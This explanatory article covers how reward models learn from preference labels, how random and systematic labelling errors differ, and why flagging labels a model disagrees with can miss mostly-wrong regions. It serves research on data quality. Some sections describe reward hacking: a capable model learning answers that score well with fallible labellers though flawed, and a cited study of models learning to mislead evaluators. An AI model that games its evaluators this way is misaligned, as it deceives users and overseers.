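# Finding systematically mislabelled regions in the preference data that train reward models

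## Reward models, preference labels and two kinds of label error

Preference data are records of which of two AI responses to the same request somebody judged to be better. AI developers collect them because nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an open-ended question, but most people can tell which of two answers is better. A reward model is a neural network that learns from these records to score any response, and developers then use the scores to train a chatbot. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

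Some of the preference labels are wrong. Scattered errors do limited damage, but a reward model can learn errors that follow a pattern, and the chatbot can then learn them from the reward model. Having careful people recheck every label would cost far too much, so researchers have looked for ways to find the patterned errors in bulk. One idea is to use a trained model's predictions.

### From one comparison to a trained chatbot

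*Lecture 2* of Lambert's course on RLHF gives a toy example. The prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. Response A attributes the colour to Rayleigh scattering, in which air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. Response B attributes it to light interacting with the atmosphere "and stuff". The labeller marks A as better. The prompt and its two responses are a preference pair, and the recorded choice is a preference label.

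Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen response is often not correct in any absolute sense, only better than the alternative shown. A preference label can therefore be good even when both responses are wrong.

The usual reward model is a language model with one extra layer on the end, which turns the network's internal summary of prompt and response into a single number, the score r. To connect scores with choices, developers borrow a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model:

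P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 points gives about 0.88. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to every score doesn't change it. Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation, not a law of nature.

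Training adjusts the network so that the recorded choices come out as probable as possible. For each pair it minimises the loss

L = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

which is close to zero when the chosen response already leads by a wide margin and grows roughly in step with the gap when it trails. Real pairs give a feel for the numbers. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, a public dataset of chatbot comparisons from the AI company Anthropic, and averaged the score gap for every pair. The first three columns below describe three of their pairs, and the last two follow from the formulas if one treats the average gap as a single model's.

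| Pair (chosen response first) | What the labeller did | Average score gap | Probability of the recorded choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A refusal, against a reply supplying an address | Chose the refusal when a user asked for a singer's home address | 9.16 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 |
| Two near-identical questions back to the user | Chose one of them when a user asked for a running routine | 0.0027 | 0.5007 | 0.69 |
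| A reply opening "That's a tough one", against one with study advice | Chose the former when a user asked how to study efficiently | −5.86 | 0.003 | 5.86 |

All ten models had trained on the label in the third row, and the loss pushed them towards it about as strongly as it can for a single pair. They still strongly preferred the other response, presumably because they had learned from thousands of other pairs in the dataset that people prefer an answer to a non-answer. Wang and colleagues class the label as incorrect.

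Once the reward model is trained, it is used to train the chatbot. The chatbot writes responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring responses more likely. The algorithm maximizes the average score minus a penalty, which is β times a measure of how far the chatbot has drifted from its starting point. The penalty is needed partly because the reward model's scores are reliable only for text similar to its training data. This stage doesn't use the preference labels directly, so errors in them can affect the chatbot only through the scores.

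### Who supplies the labels

According to Lambert, the preference datasets behind the most popular chatbots come from professional workforces, mostly through specialised vendors. He says a smaller contract costs around $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks, and he expects buyers to discard more of the early batches than the late ones. Crowd workers on online platforms supplied many of the older public datasets, including HH-RLHF. For medicine, law or hard mathematics, developers need specialists, who are expensive.

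Ordinary users also provide preference labels. Chat products sometimes show them two answers and let them pick the better one. On Arena, a public website for comparing chatbots, visitors vote for one of two responses or declare a tie. The operator decides whether to use these votes for training or only for evaluation.

The remaining labels come from machines. In mathematics, a program can pair a correct answer with an incorrect one without needing a judge. For tasks that are harder to check, developers prompt a language model, known as an LLM judge, to say which response is better. Nobody outside the companies that develop the leading models knows their current mix of human and AI labels.

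Wang and colleagues cite agreement of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and the crowd workers they employed, and 72.6% among the labellers OpenAI trained for a similar project. Chance agreement would be 50%. Low agreement doesn't by itself show error, since careful people can disagree when tastes differ or the task leaves too much open. But some disagreement comes from unreliable judgements. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 online participants to choose between chatbot responses and then explain their choices. On four trials per participant, he secretly presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to notice 91% of these swaps. One had chosen the better account of why Lucifer is called the morning star but, after the swap, praised the accuracy of the other response, which describes Lucifer as a planet.

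LLM judges do not obviously solve this problem. Wu also tested fifteen of them. Nine of the fifteen almost always objected when he calmly attributed to them a choice they had not made, but under explicit social pressure the median judge abandoned its earlier choice in 91.4% of trials. That figure excludes two models because of a flaw in the set-up.

### Random and systematic label error

Random label error means wrong labels that are unrelated to what the pairs contain. For example, a labeller might mean to choose A but record B by accident, and this slip is equally likely on any pair.

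Random label flips weaken a preference without reversing it, as long as fewer than half the labels flip and there is enough data. Suppose 80% of careful labellers would prefer A, and one label in ten flips at random. The recorded share for A becomes 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and A's lead over B in Bradley–Terry score shrinks from 1.39 to 1.05.

Wu found much the same when he trained reward models on HH-RLHF with randomly swapped labels. Swapping 10% lowered the share of pairs that the model ranked correctly by only 0.9 percentage points. The average margin by which chosen responses outscored rejected ones fell much faster. It halved at 16% corruption in a model with 86 million parameters and at 33% in one with 2 billion. As the labels carried less information, the models also relied more on the length of a response. A developer who watches only the ranking accuracy would therefore miss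 most of the damage from random error.

Which pairs are mislabelled also matters. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the narrowest leads, the signal nearly vanished, while swapping those on the 30% with the widest leads left it largely intact.

Systematic label errors are wrong labels that err in the same direction whenever a pair has some describable property. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 textbook, warns that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. If labellers tend to choose a confident wrong answer over a hesitant right one, collecting ten times as many labels for such pairs produces ten times as many errors, all favouring the confident answer.

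The property that the wrong labels share is a measurable feature of the pair, such as "one response is more confident than the other" or "one response refuses and the other complies". Pairs that share a feature, or a combination of features, form a region of the data. *What's In My Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example of a finding about a feature, that responses with emojis win 15% more often. Such a preference isn't in itself an error, since people may like emojis. Lambert lists preferences that developers do worry about, including those for long answers, flattery and agreement with the user, certain formatting, and whichever response opens better.

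In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) calculate how a bias among some raters shifts the recorded preferences. They hypothesise that people who label distressing material for long hours may come to favour replies that offer instant emotional validation. Their figures are illustrative, not measured, but the algebra holds for any such bias. If a fraction f of the labels comes from affected raters, whose choices shift by δ on a certain kind of prompt, the recorded preference moves from p to p + fδ. With f at 20% and δ at 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53 to 47. Collecting more labels does not reduce this 3-point shift and only makes the reward model more confident in the shifted preference.

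Even a three-point shift gives the favoured response a lead of about 0.12 in score. In an ideally trained chatbot, that lead multiplies the odds of producing the favoured response over its rival by e^(0.12/β), where β is the penalty. With β at 0.1, the odds more than triple, and the same increase applies to every prompt of that kind. Real training only approximates this ideal, so the size of the effect in practice is unknown.

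Labels can also be systematically biased without a biased annotator. UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, contained a scoring bug. Wu notes that people found the bug by manual inspection months after the release, and that correcting it changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples.

### Why a capable model may learn the errors

Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* (2025) describes the general problem using two reward signals. R is the signal that training actually uses, such as the answers that fallible labellers judge correct. R* is the signal that the developers intended, such as the answers that are in fact correct, which no one can access directly. The error is R − R*.

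Training pushes the chatbot to raise R. It can do that by raising R*, which means giving better answers, or by raising R − R*, which means giving answers that score higher than they should. A model can learn to do the second when label errors are systematic, because those errors are concentrated in describable kinds of answer. Random errors have no such pattern, so they allow little gain. When a right answer is hard to find but a confident tone is easy to produce, training will tend to reward the tone. This can happen without the model intending to deceive, because the training algorithm reinforces whatever scored well.

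Anthropic compares the model to a student who is cleverer than the teacher grading the tests. The student can learn to write answers that earn marks while knowing they are flawed. A weaker student couldn't do this, because it takes a good understanding of the teacher's mistakes. The problem therefore grows with capability, and the same labels might do little harm to one model but a good deal to its successor. Anthropic acknowledges that in some cases the gap between R and R* may not matter for training.

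An experiment by Wu gives a crude illustration of a reward model's score rising without an improvement in quality. He generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and let a reward model choose the best. When half of that model's training labels had been swapped at random, so that they carried no information, its score for the chosen response kept rising as it chose from more candidates. A second reward model, trained on the unaltered labels, scored the chosen responses no higher. The second model is only a stand-in for R*, and because the corruption was random, the experiment doesn't show a chatbot learning to exploit its labellers' weaknesses.

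*Cognitive Science*, an agenda from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, treats systematic human error as a research problem and attributes it to idiosyncratic prior beliefs, limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots. It states two assumptions: that the outputs have a quality somebody could in theory know, even if the labeller can't see it at the time, and that the model knows more about the task than the people judging it. The first assumption is easier to accept for computer code than for advice or poetry.

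### The proposal: look for features that go with disagreement

Finding the bad labels would be trivial if R* were available, but a developer has only the labels and a model trained on them. The study-advice pair suggests that such a model can sometimes contradict a bad label. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the average of the ten models disagreed with the recorded choice on about a quarter of the training pairs. Some of those labels are surely wrong, but in other cases the models are wrong. A second AISI agenda, UK AISI's *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation*, lists both label error and the reward model's failures to generalise as obstacles, and a disagreement alone doesn't show which of the two is responsible.

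The proposed method looks for patterns across disagreements instead of reading them one at a time. It trains a model on the preference labels and has it predict the choice for each pair, preferably pairs that it did not train on, since a model can memorise a wrong label as easily as a right one. It marks every pair where the prediction and the label differ. It then describes all the pairs by their features (length, tone, topic, whether a response refuses) and searches for the features that best predict which pairs are marked.

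Suppose a reward model's predictions differ from 20% of the labels overall, but from 45% of the labels on pairs with a short correct answer and a long incorrect one. Random labelling errors would not cluster this way. A person can read fifty pairs from that region to check whether the labellers or the model went wrong. But this search can find nothing even when the labels are badly wrong, because a model that has learned the labellers' systematic error will predict the same wrong labels.

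## When a preference label counts as wrong

A label can only be wrong by some standard, but papers on preference data often quote an error rate without stating the standard. For example, *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) reports that noise in real preference datasets often exceeds 20%, but also notes that these datasets have no ground-truth labels to check against.

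One approach is to count a label as wrong when a trained model disagrees with it. *RLTHF* (2025), which aimed to reduce human labelling effort, flipped all such labels and used the result as ground truth in all its experiments. This changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR, a dataset of summaries. Chatbots trained on the flipped labels did somewhat better against a common baseline, winning 55.7% of comparisons instead of 51.0% on HH-RLHF, and 60.2% instead of 59.4% on TL;DR. The flips therefore probably corrected more labels than they spoiled. But checking whether the model itself was wrong requires a standard that doesn't come from the model.

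### Four standards

There are four serious candidates: a verifiable answer, expert judgement, the developer's written policy, and the labeller's own considered view.

A verifiable answer is one that somebody can compute or look up. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, give the example of counting how often the name Susan occurs in a document. If two people report different numbers, at least one has miscounted. Verifiability is the firmest of the four standards, but much of what people ask chatbots has no verifiable answer. In a sample of 50 conversations, *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) found only 12 responses that made factual claims. Most of the rest dealt with recommendations, emotional matters, or general questions about politics and morals. Even factual standards often rest on somebody's judgement. *Human-AI Complementarity*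 (2025) scored ordinary raters' fact-checks against "golden" labels from higher-quality human raters.

Experts can notice things that untrained labellers miss. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) looked at conversations in which experts considered a response dismissive. In 48% of them, at least one crowdworker thought the same response validated the other person's feelings or showed understanding. No two experts disagreed in that way. Experts don't agree about everything, though. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) had two experts rate chatbots' emotional support and measured their agreement with κ, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.80 for how far a reply soothes but only 0.40 for how far it endorses, with a wide margin of error. Where experts agree that poorly, one expert's opinion is weak evidence that a label is wrong.

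A label is wrong if it departs from the written policy, which is the set of guidelines a developer gives its labellers. A policy can settle questions where there are no facts to look up and experts disagree. It can also be precise but useless. Kraus and Kroll retell how UCLA researchers classified television programmes by violence, using definitions designed to make the labellers agree. The labellers did agree, but *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

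A labeller's considered view is what they would choose when attentive and unhurried. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) propose testing for it by asking again on another day, in different words, or with the responses in a different order. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses, they found 44 cases in which someone gave identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They judged that the person had no real preference in 25 of these cases. One annotator rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. These are ratings of single responses, and choices between two responses may well be more consistent.

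Asking the labeller to explain the choice is a poorer test, since most of Wu's participants failed to notice when he attributed to them a choice they had never made. Repetition also misses some errors, because a labeller who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will answer consistently even if the developer meant something else. UK AISI lists as an open problem whether giving labellers more time to reflect helps or hurts overall, since they would then produce fewer labels.

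### Three hard cases

The four standards often agree. For example, an accidental click gives a label that is wrong by every applicable standard. The following cases are harder to judge.

| Standard | A user prefers a compliant answer to a harmful request | A labeller prefers a confident false answer | A labeller prefers prose to bullet points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable answer | Nothing to check, except whether the compliant answer is accurate | Wrong | Nothing to check, unless the prompt asked for a format |
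| Expert judgement | Depends on how dangerous the expert thinks the answer is | Wrong, if the expert spots the error | Depends on the expert's taste |
| Written policy | Wrong, if the policy forbids such help | Wrong, if the policy puts accuracy above tone | Wrong only if the policy calls for bullet points |
| Labeller's considered view | Usually right | Usually wrong, once the labeller learns of the error | Right, if the preference is stable |

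The harmful request produces the sharpest conflict. The user wanted the information and chose the response that gave it. Fact-checking may even favour that choice, because dangerous instructions can be accurate. Only a policy, or an expert thinking about the consequences, gives grounds for calling the label wrong. It also matters who gave the label. Users choose the response they want, while contractors who have been through the guidelines choose the one the chatbot should give. The same choice can therefore be a mistake when a contractor makes it and an accurate record of preference when a user does.

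All four standards usually give the same result for the confident false answer, because most people, though not all, would change their choice if shown the error. One user in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* asked about the safety of COVID vaccines and regarded the factually correct replies as propaganda. If that user had preferred a false reply, the label would have been factually wrong but consistent with the user's considered view.

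A labeller who prefers prose to another format hasn't made a mistake, unless the prompt or the policy said otherwise. The main doubt is whether the labeller has a preference at all. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) notes that human preference datasets seldom allow for indifference, so a labeller who doesn't care about the format may still have to pick a side. Such a label is arbitrary rather than wrong. If many labellers do prefer one format, the reward model will learn that preference, which is a fault only if the developer wants the labels to measure something else. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of about 137,000 votes on a French government-backed site for comparing chatbots, similarly notes that its votes measure preference and do not directly measure accuracy.

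### Pairs on which careful people divide

A pair is contested if careful labellers disagree about it, because their tastes differ or the request is unclear. The proportion of contested pairs matters a good deal when searching for wrong labels, since any model that takes a side on a contested pair will disagree with some of those labellers.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets in which several people had judged each pair. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, with three to five annotators who scored each response from 1 to 5. The original public release of HelpSteer2 left out samples with high disagreement, and Zhang and colleagues put them back. They counted a pair as divided if annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless everyone had at most a slight preference. By this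 measure, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were divided. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, at least one annotator on each side thought their choice was significantly better.

The researchers then read samples of the divided pairs to find out why people had disagreed. They arrived at ten sources in four classes.

| Class | Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
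|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The request has several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | The chatbot's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
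| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False claims, broken output and other errors | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to about 160% because a pair can have several causes. A task can be unclear, as with the request to "pretend you are a postgresql server", which can fairly be read in two ways. One response described itself as a robust and scalable database, and the other printed a command prompt and waited.

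Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' errors, but the figures only partly support this. The last row counts divided pairs in which a response contained an error that some annotators missed or cared less about, which is not the same as the share of labels that are wrong. A label is probably wrong if the annotator overlooked a false claim, but it may not be if the annotator saw the claim and thought it trivial. The scheme also has no category for carelessness. If someone clicks at random on a pair with one long and one short response, a researcher looking for a reason will naturally attribute the disagreement to length. The three researchers who did the coding also agreed only moderately when they worked independently, with κ just under 0.6. Style and ambiguity are clearly common sources of disagreement, but the share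 of divided labels that are plain mistakes remains unknown.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which used people and language models together to curate preference data, found that trained annotators also often could not say with confidence which response in such pairs was better. The project's combined method matched the original human labels on 87% of the pairs it classed as objective and 77% of those it classed as subjective.

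A Bradley–Terry model could in principle represent a divided pair. If two of four labellers choose each response, and training uses all four labels, the loss on that pair is lowest when the two responses have equal scores. But developers usually train on the majority vote, which gives a three-to-one split the same label as a unanimous choice. Zhang and colleagues trained a language model with 8 billion parameters both ways. When trained on MultiPref's majority labels, the model gave its favoured response an average probability of 0.79 on pairs where annotators agreed, and about the same on divided pairs. Even on pairs that most annotators had called a tie, the average was 0.66. Training on every individual label lowered these probabilities, but the model still didn't distinguish divided pairs from agreed ones.

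One test measured how often a pair that people disagreed on had a smaller score gap than a pair they agreed on. Guessing would give 0.5. The Bradley–Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, so a narrow gap was not a sign of disagreement. A model that predicts a spread of scores for each response, instead of a single number, scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, which is better but still modest. It ranked the pairs as accurately as the Bradley–Terry models did.

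Looking for bad labels by comparing them with a reward model's predictions can flag labels that accurately record a minority preference. Suppose three in four people prefer the longer of two answers to a question, but the dataset records only the choice of someone who prefers the shorter one. The reward model may predict the longer answer with great confidence, and its disagreement with the label would look exactly like one caused by a labelling mistake.

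LLM judges are no better at identifying contested pairs. Zhang and colleagues found that a commonly used judge named a winner in 73.8% of MultiPref's divided pairs and 73.1% of the pairs where people agreed. When annotators disagreed about whether to comply or refuse, the judge chose the compliant response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) also finds a tilt against refusals in people's votes on Arena. If developers use such a judge to label data, the labels will show a fairly uniform preference for compliance even where people are divided.

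### Errors with a right answer

Labels about factual errors are easier to call wrong, because somebody can show that the labeller was mistaken. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave an early demonstration in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They gave language models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or cautiously. Crowdworkers, who were told to check claims on Wikipedia or Google, marked whether each response contained a factual error. The researchers carefully checked a subset themselves.

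For responses in an ordinary tone, the crowdworkers reported factual errors in 4.3% and the researchers in 20.3%. For authoritative responses the figures were 2.2% and 24.6%, and for cautious ones 7.1% and 12.5%. The crowdworkers reported errors more than half as often as the researchers in cautious responses, but less than a tenth as often in authoritative ones. Their error is systematic because they missed a larger share of the factual errors when the tone was more confident.

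The models in that experiment are long out of date, and the expert ratings came from researchers who knew what they expected to find. Hosking and colleagues concede that these ratings were not strictly unbiased. The crowdworkers were paid only £0.60 to check two responses for a list of errors, which gave them little reason to research the claims. Still, developers do buy labels from people working under such conditions. When the researchers asked other crowdworkers for an overall quality score, factual errors lowered it much less than refusals did.

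Arena votes show a similar pattern. *Feedback Forensics* measures how strongly a response's properties are linked to winning, and it reports a strength of 0.11 for being more factually correct and 0.10 for making more confident statements. Explicit signals of confidence seem to matter less. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) attached confidence indicators to chatbot answers, and participants rated answers marked high-confidence only slightly more accurate than those marked low-confidence (3.77 against 3.62, about a sixth of a standard deviation).

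Labellers can also fail to reward a correct answer. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), researchers trained a model directly on whether its answers were correct, that is, on R* instead of imperfect human approval. People then evaluated its answers to 160 questions. The answers became more accurate, but people's approval rose only slightly or even fell. On question-answering tasks, the model learned to give the right answer but not to explain it convincingly, and many evaluators chose "unsure". When the researchers trained on the imperfect signal instead, approval rose much more, but people also approved wrong answers more often.

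In a small 2026 sample from *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, 9 of the 12 responses that made factual claims contained at least one error, mostly plausible ones such as inexact numbers or invented books by real authors. In two cases the user chose the option with the most mistakes. That is far too few to give a rate, but it shows that the problem still occurs with newer chatbots.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), by far the largest recent measurement, compares the accuracy of people, AI systems and the two together. It uses 35,613 judgements from 416 people on eight datasets of safety-relevant tasks. People and AI made different enough mistakes that combining them could help considerably, but this was hard to do in practice. People with AI assistance corrected the AI's errors less often, even where their overall accuracy went up.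 A developer who gives labellers an AI assistant may therefore get fewer wrong labels, but more of those that remain could be the assistant's mistakes.

### Whose standard?

None of this evidence applies to a user who knows the facts and wants something the developer would rather not provide. If a developer calls that preference an error, it seems to be presenting its own values as quality control. The same is true if it calls a minority of labellers wrong because their tastes differ from the majority's. Kraus and Kroll hold that subjective tasks have no single correct label, and that when users need to agree with a model's decisions, its training data should represent those users' preferences. On that view, a developer who reverses users' votes for compliant answers has overruled its users rather than corrected them. Ghafouri and colleagues say the question of whose judgements count is political.

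The developer's best reply is to publish a policy and describe the label as outside it, without claiming that the user was confused. Zhang and colleagues note that developers often adopt a consistent rule for contested cases, such as refusing whenever any user thinks the chatbot should. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends fact-checking for labellers who fall for fluent wrong answers, but policy-specific guidelines where helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. A published policy isn't necessarily a good one, but it lets people see which labels the developer rejected over facts and which over values, and argue about the latter.

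Being open about value judgments is harder when the data cleaning looks purely technical. Ghafouri and colleagues examined PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The less consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points lower than the more consistent half, and removing them reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of the prompts. The more consistent raters may have been better judges, but someone who puts nearly every prompt near the top of the scale will also look consistent. The researchers leave open whether such filtering improves a reward model. A developer who removes the less consistent raters to reduce noise also adopts a stricter view of harm, which no written policy will record unless the developer adds it.

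## When disagreement with a trained model points to wrong labels

When a reward model's prediction differs from a preference label, the label may be wrong, the model may be wrong, or careful people may divide on the pair. The case for suspecting the label goes in four steps:

1. Most of the preference labels are right.
2. The model learns the rule that most labels follow, instead of learning each label by heart.
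3. The rule carries over to the region where the labels are wrong.
4. The model therefore disagrees with the labels more often in that region than elsewhere.

Suppose labellers usually choose the correct answer but often choose the incorrect one when it sounds more confident. A model trained on all their labels learns the usual pattern, which is to prefer the correct answer. It applies this pattern even when the incorrect answer sounds more confident, so its predictions disagree with many of the labels on those pairs.

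This argument can fail in several ways. If most labels are wrong, the model learns the wrong rule. If the model memorises its training pairs, it reproduces their labels, right or wrong. It may also learn the labellers' exception along with the rule, so that it scores the correct answer higher unless the incorrect one sounds more confident. It then repeats the labellers' mistakes even on pairs it has never seen. Held-out predictions protect against memorising, but not against a learned exception, because the model has still trained on other pairs from the same region.

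### Two disagreement rates for the same region

In a region where every pair has a right answer, η (eta) is the share of labels that are wrong. How often a model disagrees with the region's labels depends on what it has learned about that region.

If the general rule carries over, the model predicts the right choice on every pair. It then disagrees with a label exactly when the label is wrong, so the disagreement rate is η.

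Now suppose that the model fits the region separately, and that nothing else about the pairs reveals which labels are wrong. Training pushes the predicted probability towards the share of labels on each side, so the model predicts whatever kind of answer most of the labels favour. As long as η is below one half, that is the right answer, and the disagreement rate is still η. Above one half, the model predicts the wrong answer throughout the region. It then disagrees only with the labels that are right, which are a share 1 − η of the total. One expression covers both cases:

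disagreement rate = min(η, 1 − η)

The disagreement rate can't exceed 50%. A region with 95% wrong labels would show only 5% disagreement and look like one of the cleanest in the dataset.

The turning point at one half also appears in classification theory. Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, prove that if errors fall evenly over the data, the best possible classifier withstands them up to an error rate of (c − 1)/c, where c is the number of classes. This turning point is 90% for ten classes and 50% for preference labels, which have only two possible values. When the error rate varies with the features, the turning point applies to each part of the data separately, so a dataset with few errors overall can contain a region that is past it.

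A real model may fall somewhere between the two cases. If it predicts the right answer on a share t of the region's pairs, regardless of how they were labelled, it disagrees with the labels at the rate tη + (1 − t)(1 − η). A developer can measure this rate but knows neither t nor η. A 40% rate could mean that 40% of the labels are wrong and the rule carries over completely, or that 70% are wrong and the rule carries over to only a quarter of the pairs.

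### An example with 10,000 pairs

Imagine a dataset of 10,000 preference pairs, of which 9,000 are ordinary. Region B contains 600 pairs with a short correct answer and a long incorrect one, and labellers sometimes choose the incorrect answer because it is longer. Region C contains 400 pairs with a hesitant correct answer and a confident incorrect one, and labellers usually choose the incorrect answer because it sounds confident.

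| Group | Pairs | Wrong labels | Disagreements if the general rule carries over | Disagreements if the model fits each group separately | Wrong labels after replacing them with the separately fitted predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9,000 | 900 (10%) | 900 (10%) | 900 (10%) | 0 |
| Region B | 600 | 180 (30%) | 180 (30%) | 180 (30%) | 0 |
| Region C | 400 | 280 (70%) | 280 (70%) | 120 (30%) | 400 |
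| All | 10,000 | 1,360 (13.6%) | 1,360 (13.6%) | 1,200 (12%) | 400 |

If the general rule carries over, the search works well. Region C holds 4% of the pairs but 21% of the disagreements, and every label the model disagrees with is wrong. Replacing all the labels with the model's predictions would correct the whole dataset.

If the model fits each group separately, B and C both show 30% disagreement, although B's labels are mostly right and C's are mostly wrong. The model's confidence doesn't separate them, because it gives the answer it ranks higher a probability of about 0.7 in both regions. Replacing C's labels with the model's predictions would make all 400 wrong. The developer might not notice, because the share of wrong labels in the whole dataset would fall from 13.6% to 4%. A chatbot trained on the new labels could easily do better on average while learning even more reliably that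 confident falsehoods are rewarded.

Deleting the pairs where model and label disagree would be no safer, because it would remove the 120 correct labels in C and keep the 280 wrong ones. Reading a sample of the disagreements could also mislead. A careful reader would find the label right and the model wrong every time, and might conclude that the labels in C are fine. To judge the labels in C, the reader would have to sample from the whole region, including the pairs where model and label agree.

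The 30% figure holds only if the errors within C follow no further pattern. If labellers wrongly prefer confident answers about medicine but not about geography, a model can learn that distinction too, and the disagreement rate falls further, reaching zero if the model fits the labels perfectly.

### Disagreement without error

So far every pair has had a right answer. When careful labellers prefer different responses, a model can also disagree with labels that accurately record the minority's preference. If 30% of careful labellers prefer bullet points to prose, a model that predicts prose will disagree with 30% of the labels, the same rate as in B and the separately fitted C.

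Most datasets will contain both real differences in preference and labelling mistakes. In the earlier case, 80% of careful labellers prefer response A and one label in ten flips at random, so 74% of the recorded labels favour A. A model that fits such pairs well disagrees with the other 26%. Of those 26 points, 18 come from people who prefer B and only 8 from random flips. More than two thirds of the flagged labels would therefore accurately record a minority preference.

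More data of the same kind wouldn't fix this, because different mixtures of taste and error give the same recorded share. Oyen and colleagues call it a known result that label errors can't generally be told apart from other sources of uncertainty, such as cases that could fairly belong to either class. To guarantee that a method finds wrong labels, researchers have to add an assumption, for example that some examples clearly belong to one class. Such assumptions are hard to make for preference data as a whole, since between a quarter and two fifths of pairs were divided in the datasets that Zhang and colleagues examined. They are easier to defend for pairs with a verifiable answer.

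### Are most labels right?

Researchers usually estimate label quality from how often people agree. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, cite agreement of 76% for a summarisation dataset and 73% for general instructions. In Wu's experiment with swapped choices, participants agreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time, below the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowd workers.

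Error rates can be estimated from these agreement figures with a simple model. If every pair has a right answer and two labellers err independently at the same rate e, they agree at the rate (1 − e)² + e², the chance that both are right or both are wrong. Agreement of 76% then implies an error rate of 14%, and 73% implies 16%. For 63% and 56.1%, the error rates are about a quarter and a third. Wu gives a lower estimate of 10–15% baseline noise for HH-RLHF, and under any of these estimates most of the labels are right.

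The assumptions are doubtful, however. Honest differences of taste lower agreement without anyone being wrong, which would make these error rates too high. Shared mistakes would make them too low, because two labellers who are both misled by a confident tone agree. The equation also has a second solution, because labellers who were wrong 84% of the time would agree as often as those who were wrong 16% of the time. An 84% error rate is implausible for a whole dataset but quite possible for a small region full of convincing falsehoods.

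The argument still holds if most labels in some regions are wrong, as long as most are right among the pairs that teach the model the general rule. In the example, these are the 9,000 ordinary pairs. A bias that affects labels of every kind, such as a general preference for longer responses, would corrupt the rule itself.

### Does a reward model learn the rule or the labels?

Shen and colleagues tested this by deliberately flipping preference labels in four datasets, including HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, using four language models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. With 30% of the labels flipped, the reward models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their best accuracy on evaluation pairs. If they had memorized each label, their accuracy should have fallen much further.

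The percentages slightly understate the loss, because random guessing already gets half the pairs right. If a model starts at 70% accuracy and keeps 78.9% of it, it ends at about 55% and has lost most of its advantage over guessing. The 78.9% figure was the lowest result and came from a 7-billion-parameter model on HH-RLHF. Most of the others were above 90%.

Shen and colleagues also found that as they flipped more labels, the predicted probability of the chosen response moved towards 0.5, so the models became less certain instead of learning the opposite preference. Wu found the same in his own experiment on HH-RLHF's 160,800 training pairs. With no labels flipped, his smaller model was highly confident and correct on 39% of test pairs. With 50% flipped, that share was close to zero, and the share on which it was highly confident and wrong had not risen.

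This supports the second step of the argument, at least for random errors. A model trained on randomly flipped labels is unlikely to contradict a correct label with high confidence.

Wu's results are less reassuring about individual pairs. Flipping 10% of the training labels barely lowered the smaller model's accuracy, but the model changed its choice on 11% of the test pairs. These changes mostly cancelled out, since about 6% of the pairs went from matching the test label to contradicting it and about 5% went the other way. With 30% flipped, accuracy fell by 4.5 points and the model changed its choice on 20% of the pairs. Some of the changes may be ordinary variation between training runs. Still, a developer who uses the model to find bad labels needs its individual predictions, which are much less stable than its accuracy.

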